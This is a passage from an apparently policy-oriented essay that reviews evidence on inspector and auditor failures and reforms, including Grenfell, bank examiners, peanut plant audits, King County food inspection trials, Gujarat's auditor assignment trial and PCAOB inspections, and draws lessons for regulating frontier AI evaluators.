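Examiners in New York had described a similar reluctance 14 years earlier. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study the Reserve Bank's supervision before the financial crisis. Beim (2014) described the assignment to a Senate committee.

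Many interviewees thought that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had been slow to look for problems or follow them up. Examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Examiners also found it "demoralizing" when senior managers did not support them against banks' complaints, as quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

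One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of the report, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

This deference resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described, which statistics on bank examiners' careers would not detect. But the interviews took place just after a crisis, when staff had reason to blame the institution's culture. The interviews also do not show that the banks set out to create the deference, so they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

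### A superior rating for a contaminated plant

In the fall of 2008, people across the United States began falling ill with salmonella from products made by Peanut Corporation of America (PCA). By 19 March 2009, the outbreak had sickened at least 691 people, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). 6abc reported that authorities blamed it for at least nine deaths. Congress investigated the outbreak in hearings, beginning with the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009).

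In March 2008, about six months before the outbreak, the audit firm AIB International inspected PCA's plant in Blakely, Georgia. It scored the plant 910 out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, according to Food Engineering. The plant had received the same rating in 2007. PCA paid for the audits, and its customer Kellogg relied on them, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*.

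By AIB's own account, the auditor was concerned about mold, maintenance and a lack of leadership in quality assurance. A second firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, audited the plant in April 2008, raised the same concerns and gave it 91 out of 100. The two firms' scores were almost identical and both far too generous, so there was little noise between them but a large shared bias. Hiring a second auditor would not have warned Kellogg. Both firms evidently deducted few points for their concerns, so a customer who looked only at the score would have missed them. An AI developer could similarly publish an evaluator's favorable overall verdict and leave out the evaluator's reservations.

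The auditor may not have known how serious the plant's problems were. Peanut paste made there on 25 January 2008 had tested positive for salmonella, according to the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2009), the record of a later government inspection. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Peanut Executive Takes the Fifth* reports that the company also shipped contaminated products with a false, homemade certificate of purity. A company willing to forge certificates might have deceived even an auditor paid by somebody else. An auditor with the right to get test results directly from the laboratory would have been harder to deceive.

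The best evidence that payment mattered comes from Nestlé. Its own auditors visited PCA's plants in 2002 and 2006, and Nestlé rejected the company as a supplier. Nestlé would have suffered if it had bought contaminated peanuts, while AIB risked losing a client if it gave a low score. But Nestlé and AIB visited in different years, and Nestlé may have had stricter standards. Rep. Bart Stupak, who led the investigation, saw "an obvious and inherent conflict of interest" in AIB's position. The conflict was real, but that does not prove it changed AIB's score.

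A similar failure in 2011 had a different explanation. Another auditor rated Jensen Farms in Colorado "superior" a few weeks before investigators linked its cantaloupes to a deadly outbreak of Listeria, another foodborne infection. According to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), the auditor had checked the farm only against basic industry standards, not the government's guidance on produce. An honest auditor using those standards could have given the same rating. Partly on the auditor's advice, the farm had also bought a used machine that the government later named as a probable factor in the outbreak.

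### Knowledge, nerve and incentive

The three cases call for different remedies. At Grenfell, the main failure was Hoban's lack of knowledge. With a smaller caseload he could have visited the site more often, but he had already seen the panels and insulation without recognizing the danger. The inquiry notes that builders had put similar materials on other buildings over 18 meters tall. Other inspectors presumably accepted them, and it is unlikely that all of those inspectors had as many projects as Hoban. Still, training alone would not have been enough, because he approved the plans against the advice of a colleague who had expertise.

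SVB's examiners knew enough to act sooner than they did. They were responding to what they believed their superiors wanted, so it is a little unfair to blame the delay only on a lack of nerve. A more courageous examiner might have written a stronger memo and still waited months for agreement. Managers would have to fix this, and could do so by setting deadlines for escalating problems and supporting examiners when banks complain.

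The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) case is the clearest example of a bad incentive, but it has the least evidence about what the auditor was thinking. Fraud, a scoring system that treated serious concerns lightly, and the wish to keep a client could each have produced the rating. Trials that changed who pays the auditor can separate these causes, which a congressional hearing cannot do.

Hoban and the bank examiners were too accommodating even though they did not work for the organizations they were checking. Making AI inspectors public employees is therefore not a sufficient safeguard either. An official at the EU AI Office would not lose a client by objecting to a model, but could lack the expertise to recognize a danger or the support to act on it.

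### What a disaster cannot show

Inquiries study inspections that failed, which makes it easy to mistake common conditions for causes. Suppose 80 percent of disastrous inspections involved an overworked inspector. This would be strong evidence that overwork contributes to failure if only 20 percent of successful inspections involved one, but no evidence if 80 percent of those did too. An inquiry into one disaster can't establish either percentage. Hoban had more than a hundred other projects, and the inquiry had no reason to find out how well he inspected them.

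Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its reviewers already knew which facts about SVB had turned out to matter, and that they might have reached different conclusions with more time. An examiner in 2021 had to pick out the liquidity problem from a long list of complaints while interest rates were still close to zero.

Witnesses may also remember events in ways that protect them. Hoban said at the hearing that he had checked a certificate for the panels. He had not mentioned this in any of his written statements, and the inquiry treated the recollection as unreliable. The council had lost its paper file on the project, though the file might not have helped much because the council routinely discarded documents from closed files. AIB had its reputation to defend when it described its audit, and the Federal Reserve was investigating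 itself.

The inquiries are more reliable about the order of events than about causes. They establish that a surveyor saw combustible insulation on a tower and let it stay, and that examiners had agreed on a downgrade weeks before a bank failed. To find out how often such things happen without a disaster, a regulator would have to pick ordinary inspections at random and investigate them just as thoroughly.

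## Tests of ways to make inspectors more consistent

The public health department of Seattle and King County has come close to examining ordinary inspections in this way. It oversees about 11,000 food businesses, and since 2005 has changed its forms, supervision and public ratings in ways that let researchers measure how inspectors responded. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, worked on all of these studies, several of them with Becky Elias, who managed the department's food program. Elias was helping to evaluate her own program, but the studies report a costly, disappointing result as well as a success.

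### Two inspectors in one kitchen

The department randomly chose half of its food inspectors for 16 weeks of peer review. One day a week, each of them inspected restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each kitchen separately and then compared their forms. Inspectors also met every week to discuss parts of the health code that were hard to apply. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) compared the two halves of the staff on more than 28,000 inspections they had carried out alone.

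*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the pairs on the joint visits cited major items differently 60 percent of the time, even when they agreed about the risks in the kitchen. Part of the trouble was that the code let inspectors record the same problem as different violations. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) gives the example of sanitizer left on a surface that touches food, which one inspector might record as adulterated food and another as contamination from raw meat.

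Inspectors could have agreed about nearly every item and still produced the 60 percent figure. On a form with 25 items, a pair that disagrees about each item 3.6 percent of the time will disagree about at least one item in 60 percent of visits, if the disagreements are independent. Similarly, two evaluators using a long list of AI safety tests could agree on nearly every test and still seldom submit identical reports.

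Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors found by 17 to 19 percent and made their results more alike. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The program therefore reduced differences in leniency by making lenient inspectors stricter.

This probably also made the inspections more accurate. The county's inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3 percent of inspections, while federal inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed them in 76 percent of visits. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the FDA's inspectors were gathering data and had no owner to argue with, but a gap that large suggests that the county was missing many violations.

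The trial tested watching a colleague and weekly meetings together, so it cannot separate their effects. Some inspectors may also have become stricter because they did not want to look lax in front of their peers. The department employed nearly 40 food inspectors in 2005. If the number was similar during the trial, each half was small enough for a few unusual people to affect the result.

Substantial differences between inspectors remained after the trial. The department still extended peer review to all of its food inspectors, and managers use the results to decide what training to offer. Inspectors now do peer reviews every month or two instead of every week, a schedule that the trial did not test and that may work less well.

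AI evaluators could copy the procedure by having two people score the same model separately and then compare their reasons. The King County result suggests this would also improve the evaluations they later do alone. But evaluators from different organizations would need the developer's permission to compare notes, and their confidentiality agreements may forbid it.

### Checklists and labels

Checklists are a cheaper remedy, and they became popular after the surgeon Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) recommended them for almost any complex work. King County had introduced one four years earlier, largely by accident, when it adopted a new health code and form. Inspectors now had to mark each of the more serious "red" items as in or out of compliance, but for the less serious "blue" items they still wrote down whatever violations they noticed.

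Ho and colleagues found 15 items whose meaning had not changed and compared how often 37 inspectors cited them before and after the new form. The data covered 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009.

| Items with unchanged meaning | Cited before | Cited after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red items, now on the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% | −0.1 points |
| Blue items, still left to memory | 4.4% | 4.2% | −0.2 points |
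| One item promoted from blue to red | 7.5% | 11.0% | +3.5 points |

Comparing red items before and after 2005 would not separate the effect of the checklist from other changes in those years, such as cleaner restaurants. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the blue items from the change in the red ones. The result is −0.1 − (−0.2), a rise of 0.1 percentage points relative to the blue items. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the checklist, which is reasonable because they did so before 2005. The full analysis also allowed for differences between restaurants and between inspectors, and it found no detectable effect.

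The study found no clear effect from the checklist, despite having a large amount of data. Its standard errors are consistent with a rise of at most about 15 percent in the odds that an inspector would cite a checklist item, so any benefit was probably smaller than that of peer review. The checklist also did not reduce the differences between inspectors.

By contrast, inspectors cited the promoted item almost 50% more often after the department reclassified it as critical. The item requires food workers to hold a current training card, and that requirement had not changed. However, this is only one item, and the department also moved it from near the bottom of the form to second place and added it to the checklist. The study cannot show which change caused the increase, although results for the other red items suggest that it was not the checklist.

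The increase in citations may not have been an improvement. Of the 20 large metropolitan areas that Ho and colleagues checked, only King County put training for all food workers in its most serious class of violations, and the evidence that such training makes kitchens safer is mixed. Inspectors may have spent time on training cards that they could have spent checking how raw chicken was handled. A regulator that labels some AI safety duties as critical should expect auditors to concentrate on them, whether or not it chose the right ones.

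Defenders of checklists can fairly object that King County did little to make its checklist work. The department didn't train inspectors to use it, and their habits were well established. In 2017 the median employee of the food program had been there for 15 years. The best-known success of checklists came from eight hospitals where surgical complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. Those hospitals had applied to take part, and they also got training, data on their own failures and a push for better teamwork. Even in medicine, Ho and colleagues found that of 21 results from randomized trials, 11 were positive, nine were inconclusive and one was negative.

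The King County result suggests that reminders alone do little. A checklist that also determines the sanction, like the Belgian food agency's, constrains an inspector much more.

### Grades in the window

In 2017 King County began requiring restaurants to display a rating, from "excellent" down to "needs to improve". Supporters of such grades expect customers to avoid badly rated restaurants, which gives owners a reason to clean up. They often cited a study that found 20 percent fewer hospital admissions for foodborne illness after Los Angeles County introduced grades. But Southern California had a record salmonella outbreak just before grading began, which offers another explanation for the drop.

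The county would not leave any restaurants ungraded, so an ordinary trial with an untreated group was impossible. In *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) instead randomized the order in which regions received grades. They grouped ZIP codes into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness, and the county introduced grades in one region per quarter. If grades prevent illness, illness should fall in each region when grades are introduced there.

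None of the health measures improved detectably. Where grades were in force, reported illness was higher by 0.15 cases per 10,000 people per quarter (confidence interval from 0.07 lower to 0.44 higher), and hospital admissions barely changed. The trial had about an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. But even a 7 percent reduction in illness, the most optimistic reading of the results, would be worth only about $220,000 a year. Preparing the grading system had taken 5 to 20 percent of the effort of an $11 million program for two years.

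The county also hired independent observers, whom the FDA helped train. For 18 months they recorded unsafe practices in restaurants without reporting them to the owners or giving grades. They saw no clear change in how restaurants handled food. But the county's own inspectors cited noticeably fewer critical violations, which counted toward the grade, and about as many minor ones, which did not.

This looks like grade inflation, meaning that scores improve while conditions stay the same. In San Diego, where a restaurant needed 90 points for an A, scores clustered just above 90. Restaurants are unlikely to have cleaned their kitchens to exactly that standard. An inspector there said in 1980 that he usually warned a restaurant that was about to get 89. Restaurants are more likely to dispute a B posted in the window than a private note about a dirty shelf.

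The evidence that grades caused the fall in critical citations in King County is weaker than the published summaries suggest. Handan-Nader and colleagues acknowledge in a note that these citations fell in all four regions at once in early 2017, not in the random order in which grading was introduced, and that the effect is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for each quarter separately. Many inspectors had also just moved to new areas. The researchers think inspectors became lenient in anticipation of grading, which is plausible because all of them knew grades were coming, but this part of the evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial.

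Evaluators would have a similar reason to round up if their verdicts on AI developers were published. A developer has much more to lose from a failing grade than a restaurant does, and it has better lawyers to contest the grade.

### Ranking restaurants against their neighbors

King County knew that its inspectors differed in strictness before it introduced food safety grades. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, compared inspectors' average scores before and after the county moved them to new areas. Inspectors who had been strict or lenient in their old areas remained so in their new ones, so the differences came mostly from the inspectors rather than the neighborhoods.

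The department therefore grades each restaurant against others in its ZIP code, where one inspector usually does most of the inspections. Suppose a lenient inspector gives three restaurants in one ZIP code 4, 10 and 16 violation points, and a strict inspector gives three equally clean restaurants in another 14, 20 and 26. With a countywide limit of 12 points, two of the lenient inspector's restaurants would get the top grade and none of the strict inspector's would. Ranking within each ZIP code gives the two groups the same grades.

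The county also averages each restaurant's last four routine inspections, because older ones barely help predict the next score. It counts only critical violations. In 378 joint inspections from the peer review trial, pairs of inspectors agreed more often about critical violations than about minor ones.

The adjustment assumes that restaurants in different ZIP codes are about equally clean, so a good restaurant surrounded by excellent ones gets a worse grade than it deserves. It also cannot separate restaurants that an inspector scored the same. In Tukwila, a city south of Seattle, 27 of the 176 restaurants had the same average under a lenient inspector, so the formula had to give them all the same grade. The adjustment keeps an inspector who is lenient with everyone from handing out extra top grades, but it does not stop an inspector from favoring a particular restaurant.

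Elected officials objected to the ZIP code rule, and Ho and Elias concede that it is hard to explain to the public. According to Seattle Weekly's *How Good is “Good”?*, the health department's blog did not explicitly mention the curve until a month before the first sign went up.

A more consistent score is also a poor guide to diners' chances of getting sick. Restaurants that investigators later linked to an illness had averaged about 18 critical points at their previous inspection, compared with 10 for the rest. But a cutoff low enough to flag half of the restaurants linked to illness would also flag more than a third of the others, according to Ashwood and colleagues' figures.

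Regulators could not easily use this correction for frontier AI. It works because each inspector scores dozens of restaurants, but an AI evaluator may see only three or four developers. A curve based on so few would mostly reflect which companies the evaluator happened to assess.

### Broad standards and detailed rules

Legislators often respond to inconsistent enforcement by writing more detailed rules. John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite argued in *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) that this can make enforcement less consistent. They compared nursing home inspection in Australia, which used 31 broad standards about residents' lives, with inspection in the United States, where by one count inspectors enforced more than a thousand regulations. They reported that inspectors applied the Australian standards more reliably.

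The likely reason is that nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. Ho quotes a study which concluded that American inspectors do not cope with the task and forget some standards completely. If each inspector remembers a different subset, two of them can correctly apply every rule they remember and still produce different reports. Inspectors with 31 standards have to consider all of them and can discuss the doubtful ones. The detailed American code also contained vague terms, since inspectors had to judge whether a home "maintains or enhances each resident's dignity".

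The two countries differed in more than their rules, which weakens the comparison. Australian inspectors also held a conference at the end of each visit, and *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reports that the Braithwaites found this could promote consistency. The advantage may therefore have come partly from discussion, as it may have in King County.

Agreement can also be misleading when most homes pass. If two inspectors each pass 95 percent of homes at random, they will agree 90.5 percent of the time. Broad standards make this problem more likely if inspectors give homes the benefit of the doubt.

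Ho and Sherman, however, cite research on criminal sentencing which found that rules can reduce differences between judges. A judge applies a sentencing rule to a short list of facts, whereas an inspector must first find the facts in a large building. Precise rules may therefore help when there are few of them, and the problem in American nursing homes may have been the number of rules.

When King County merged several minor items on its food inspection form into one in 2005, inspectors cited them about as often as before, so nothing obvious was lost. Ho and colleagues later tried a form with only ten questions, such as whether staff washed their hands properly, in more than 400 inspections. They report that the form was quick to use and that inspectors agreed well with one another, but they do not directly compare it with the full form. Meanwhile, the FDA's model food code grew from 21 pages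 in 1934 to 698 in 2009.

This evidence partly supports the EU's vague wording on AI. Officials can apply a term such as "adequate" cybersecurity consistently if they have only a few such terms to apply and regularly compare how they apply them. Replacing such terms with several hundred technical requirements could make enforcement less consistent, because each official would check a different part of the list.

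### What other agencies have tried

Ho and Sherman reviewed seven ways of improving frontline decisions, drawing mainly on randomized trials and natural experiments in schools, hospitals and job centers. Only one randomized trial, the one in King County, had tested peer review in a government agency. The table gives examples of the evidence for the other six.

| Tool | Evidence | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
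| Training | Short courses for police in India made crime victims more satisfied | Almost nobody has tested training given before the job starts |
| Monitoring | Tracking by smartphone nearly doubled inspections of health clinics in Pakistan | The effect seems to have faded over time |
| Publishing results | No consistent improvement in medical care | Schools moved pupils into categories exempt from the ratings |
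| Pay for performance | Modest gains in some areas of health care | Job-training centers chose applicants who were easy to place |
| Audits | Government audits of village roads in Indonesia reduced missing spending by 8 percent | Some auditors underreport violations, though paying them from a central pool reduced this in Gujarat, India |
| Internal appeals | New York restaurant scores were no more consistent after appeal hearings than before | The cases that people appeal are not typical |

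Ho and Sherman conclude that ongoing supervision, including peer review, works better than checking decisions afterwards. The ranking is rough because the studies measured outcomes as different as nurses' attendance and pupils' test scores. Few measured consistency, and hardly any were about inspectors. Ho also ran the peer review trial, though he and Sherman call for much more study of peer review in government.

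Appeals can also fail to correct leniency. An American immigration judge can most easily avoid review by granting the applicant some form of relief, and an inspector can avoid it by finding nothing wrong. If AI developers could appeal evaluations, they would contest the harsh ones, and no one would review the lenient ones unless the regulator also checked a random sample.

New York City began assigning restaurant inspectors at random to try to curb corruption, after over half of its inspectors had been caught up in an extortion scandal in the late 1980s. Random assignment makes it harder for an inspector and an owner to build a corrupt relationship, but it did not make the city's inspectors consistent. In 2009, when 28 violation points counted as a failure, some inspectors averaged 15 points and others 50, according to Ho. Assigning AI auditors at random would stop developers from choosing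 the most lenient one, but some developers would still get a lenient auditor by luck.

### Choosing where to look

The strongest evidence for leaving inspectors some discretion comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants. The regulator normally decided which plants to visit, but these were chosen at random.

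The extra inspections increased plants' compliance only slightly. Total pollution did not fall significantly, according to Ho and Sherman's summary of an earlier version of the study. Only plants already close to the legal limit responded.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. They estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

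That last figure comes from a mathematical model that assumes the regulator chose its visits to cut pollution as much as possible. A regulator that was protecting some plants would have chosen differently. The finding that random visits caught fewer extreme polluters does not depend on the model, and it is hard to explain unless the regulator's staff knew something useful about which plants to visit.

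The Gujarat and King County results are compatible because they concern different decisions. Gujarat's regulator used its discretion to choose which plants to visit, while King County's inspectors used theirs to decide what to write down in the kitchen. An agency can let experienced staff follow their suspicions about where to inspect and still make them compare scores with a colleague. Similarly, a regulator can limit bank examiners' ratings without restricting which files they open.

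Mistakes in targeting can also go unnoticed, because an agency records no violations at sites that no one visits. The German inspectors who put off trips to distant plants were using discretion too. An agency could check whether its staff were overlooking anything by choosing a small share of its visits at random, though some of those visits would be less productive.

Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, deciding what to examine matters more than deciding which company to examine. A regulator could require a short set of tests for every model and let evaluators decide how to use the rest of their time. An evaluator who noticed a model behaving oddly in one test could then investigate further, which the Belgian inspector could no longer do once his agency was counting his visits.

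## Tests of ways to make auditors more independent

Gujarat's environmental regulator tested a new way to hire private auditors at the same time as it tested extra inspections. A lottery decided which plants could choose their auditor, so the two groups of plants should have been much alike. In the factory audits, by contrast, suppliers that paid for their own audits got milder reports, but they may also have had fewer problems.

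### The Gujarat trial

From 1996, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a certified private firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm.

The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

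The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
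- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without having warned the auditors that this could happen.

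| Result | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

In the first row, auditors chosen by the plants reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but the figure from the back-checks was 56 percent. The reform cut that gap by about 80 percent. Some auditors were still dishonest, since those at the assigned plants reported far too many dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good.

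Six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants that discharged without further treatment, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

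Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close plants or had their power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

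Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. An honest report on an AI model might change little if no one could use it to delay the model's release.

### The same auditor under two systems

One possible explanation is that honest audit firms signed up for the new system and dishonest ones stayed away. The trial can test this because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year.

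These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so differences between firms do not explain the result. Better equipment bought with the higher pay does not explain it either, because firms could have used that equipment at every plant. The same-firm comparison is less certain when it uses the back-checks, because there were far fewer of them. It shows an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur about 12 percent of the time if the reform had no effect.

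So a firm could file false readings for one plant and accurate ones for another in the same season. Removing a few bad firms from the register would not have fixed Gujarat's audits, because the remaining firms would have faced the same temptation.

### Why the four parts come as a package

The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from any one of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little alone. Without back-checks, auditors who were paid more could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. Back-checks would deter less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

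Two comparisons give suggestive evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant that hired them also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realized they could be checked there again. Neither comparison was randomized, and the jump could have come from anything else that changed for the assigned plants at that time.

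This matters for AI bills that would let developers pick their own auditor. Such bills might include back-checks or minimum fees, but the Gujarat trial did not estimate how well those would work without assigned auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300 per plant, but the cost figure covers only the pollution-control equipment that plants bought, not the expense of running it. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks for its environmental auditors, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. The trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

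### When honesty pays

A simple inequality shows why assignment and back-checks reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and knows that the client will leave if the report mentions it. Reporting it pays when

chance of detection × loss if caught > value of the client's repeat business

In this invented example, an auditor expects a total of $1 million in future profit from its clients. A regulator back-checks 20 percent of audits, a back-check always exposes a false report, and an auditor caught lying loses its license and every client. The expected loss from lying is therefore 20 percent of $1 million, or $200,000.

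| Client's share of the auditor's business | Value of keeping the client | Expected loss from lying | Which pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Honesty |
| 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | Neither |
| 60% | $600,000 | $200,000 | Lying |

With these penalties, an auditor earns more by reporting honestly only if the client's share of its business is smaller than the chance of detection. If an auditor has ten equal clients, the regulator has to catch more than 10 percent of false reports. If one client provides 60 percent of the business, the regulator has to catch more than 60 percent of false reports about that client, or add fines large enough to make up the difference. Frontier AI auditors are likely to depend this heavily on one client because there are so few developers.

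Real back-checks also miss some false reports. Pollution varies from day to day, so a low reading can be honest, and an AI model may have changed by the time a second team tests it. If back-checks exposed only half of the false reports they covered, the chance of detection would fall to 10 percent, and an auditor would need more than ten equal clients before honest reporting became more profitable than false reporting.

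The auditor in this example lies for one client. Suppose instead that all ten clients want a false report and can easily find someone else to write one. An honest auditor would lose all of them, while an auditor who lies for all ten has an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of escaping every back-check and keeping all the business. Back-checks can therefore fail to deter lying in such a market even though they catch most of the liars.

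Assigning auditors at random makes repeat business worth almost nothing to them, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports. Auditors are still tempted to skip the work, however. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. With a 20 percent chance of detection, auditors would be deterred from inventing the readings only if they expected getting caught to cost them more than 130,000 rupees, or nearly three audit fees. The accuracy bonus alone was too small to deter this, since the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid. Auditors presumably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

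A developer can also offer an evaluator something other than repeat business, such as a job. Random assignment does nothing about that.

### Inspecting the auditors

Regulators can also raise the chance of detection by inspecting auditors' files. The best-studied example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In each inspection, it reviews a sample of the firm's audits and publishes the serious deficiencies it finds.

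*Blind Spots*, a conference paper on PCAOB inspections, explains that the board's effect is hard to measure inside the United States because the board gained power over every US auditor of listed companies and began its inspections alongside other reforms. But the law also covers foreign auditors whose clients are listed in the United States, and some governments refused to let the inspectors in. This left two groups of foreign auditors under the same US rules, and the PCAOB could inspect only one group.

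Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating reported profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, and the pattern appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

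The effect also seems to reach companies the PCAOB has no authority over. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality?*, studied foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. These clients' audits improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that one might come. Auditors probably find it easier to change their methods for all clients than to use better ones only on audits the PCAOB can inspect.

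Countries that refused inspections may have differed from the others in ways that changed over time. The measures of quality are also indirect. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors had found. Some predicted deficiencies as expected, but audits that warned of a client's possible failure were more likely to be deficient. An auditor may use such a warning as a disclaimer. More warnings are therefore weak evidence of better audits, so Lamoreaux's other two results matter more.

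A broader study, *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (2026), by Ann Vanstraelen, Lamoreaux and three others, covers boards around the world over two decades. It finds some evidence that the boards improved audits, but the result depends on how one measures quality and designs the analysis. In its summary of the study, Amsterdam Business School states more firmly that quality rose, and adds that publishing inspection findings and having enforcement powers seemed to help.

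Daniel Aobdia had access to the PCAOB's confidential records from 2003 to 2013. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), when inspectors criticized an audit, the firm spent 9 percent more hours on that client the following year, and its partners spent 20 percent more. Two years later, these clients had to correct their published accounts less often. Auditors also spent more time on uninspected audits if inspectors had criticized another audit by the same office or partner.

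But the quality of audits that passed inspection fell the next year, and the hours spent on them fell a year after that. Passing made another inspection of the same client less likely, and auditors may also have concluded that they were doing more than they needed to. Some of both changes may be due to chance, since an unusually bad audit tends to be followed by a better one and an unusually good audit by a worse one. Chance would not explain, however, why partners worked so many more hours. Aobdia suggests making some inspections random, so that a firm that has just passed cannot relax.

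The largest firms each had about 1,000 audits a year, of which the PCAOB inspected about 50, or 5 percent. By the inequality above, a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter a firm only for clients worth less than 5 percent of its business, even if the penalty were closure. Most clients of a giant firm are smaller than that. But the partner in charge of an audit may have only a few clients, and losing one could damage the partner's career. An AI audit firm could therefore be financially independent of a developer while the person leading the audit was not.

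Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, asked 170 inspectors from 20 countries why auditors respond to inspections. Eighty percent agreed that auditors wanted to avoid criticism in the inspection report, and 74 percent that they wanted to avoid fines and other enforcement. Inspectors tend to believe in their own work, and auditors interviewed in other research have been much more critical of it. But the inspectors were frank about cheating. Only 8 percent said that auditors never altered closed files before an inspection, and only a third said that auditors never obtained confidential inspection plans; another 48 percent said each was rare. Inspections improved audit quality less in countries where inspectors suspected leaks.

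An unannounced back-check avoids most of this because it repeats the measurement instead of reviewing the auditor's file. An AI regulator that inspected only evaluators' records could find them complete without learning whether the tests were any good.

### When the inspectors' own results look too good

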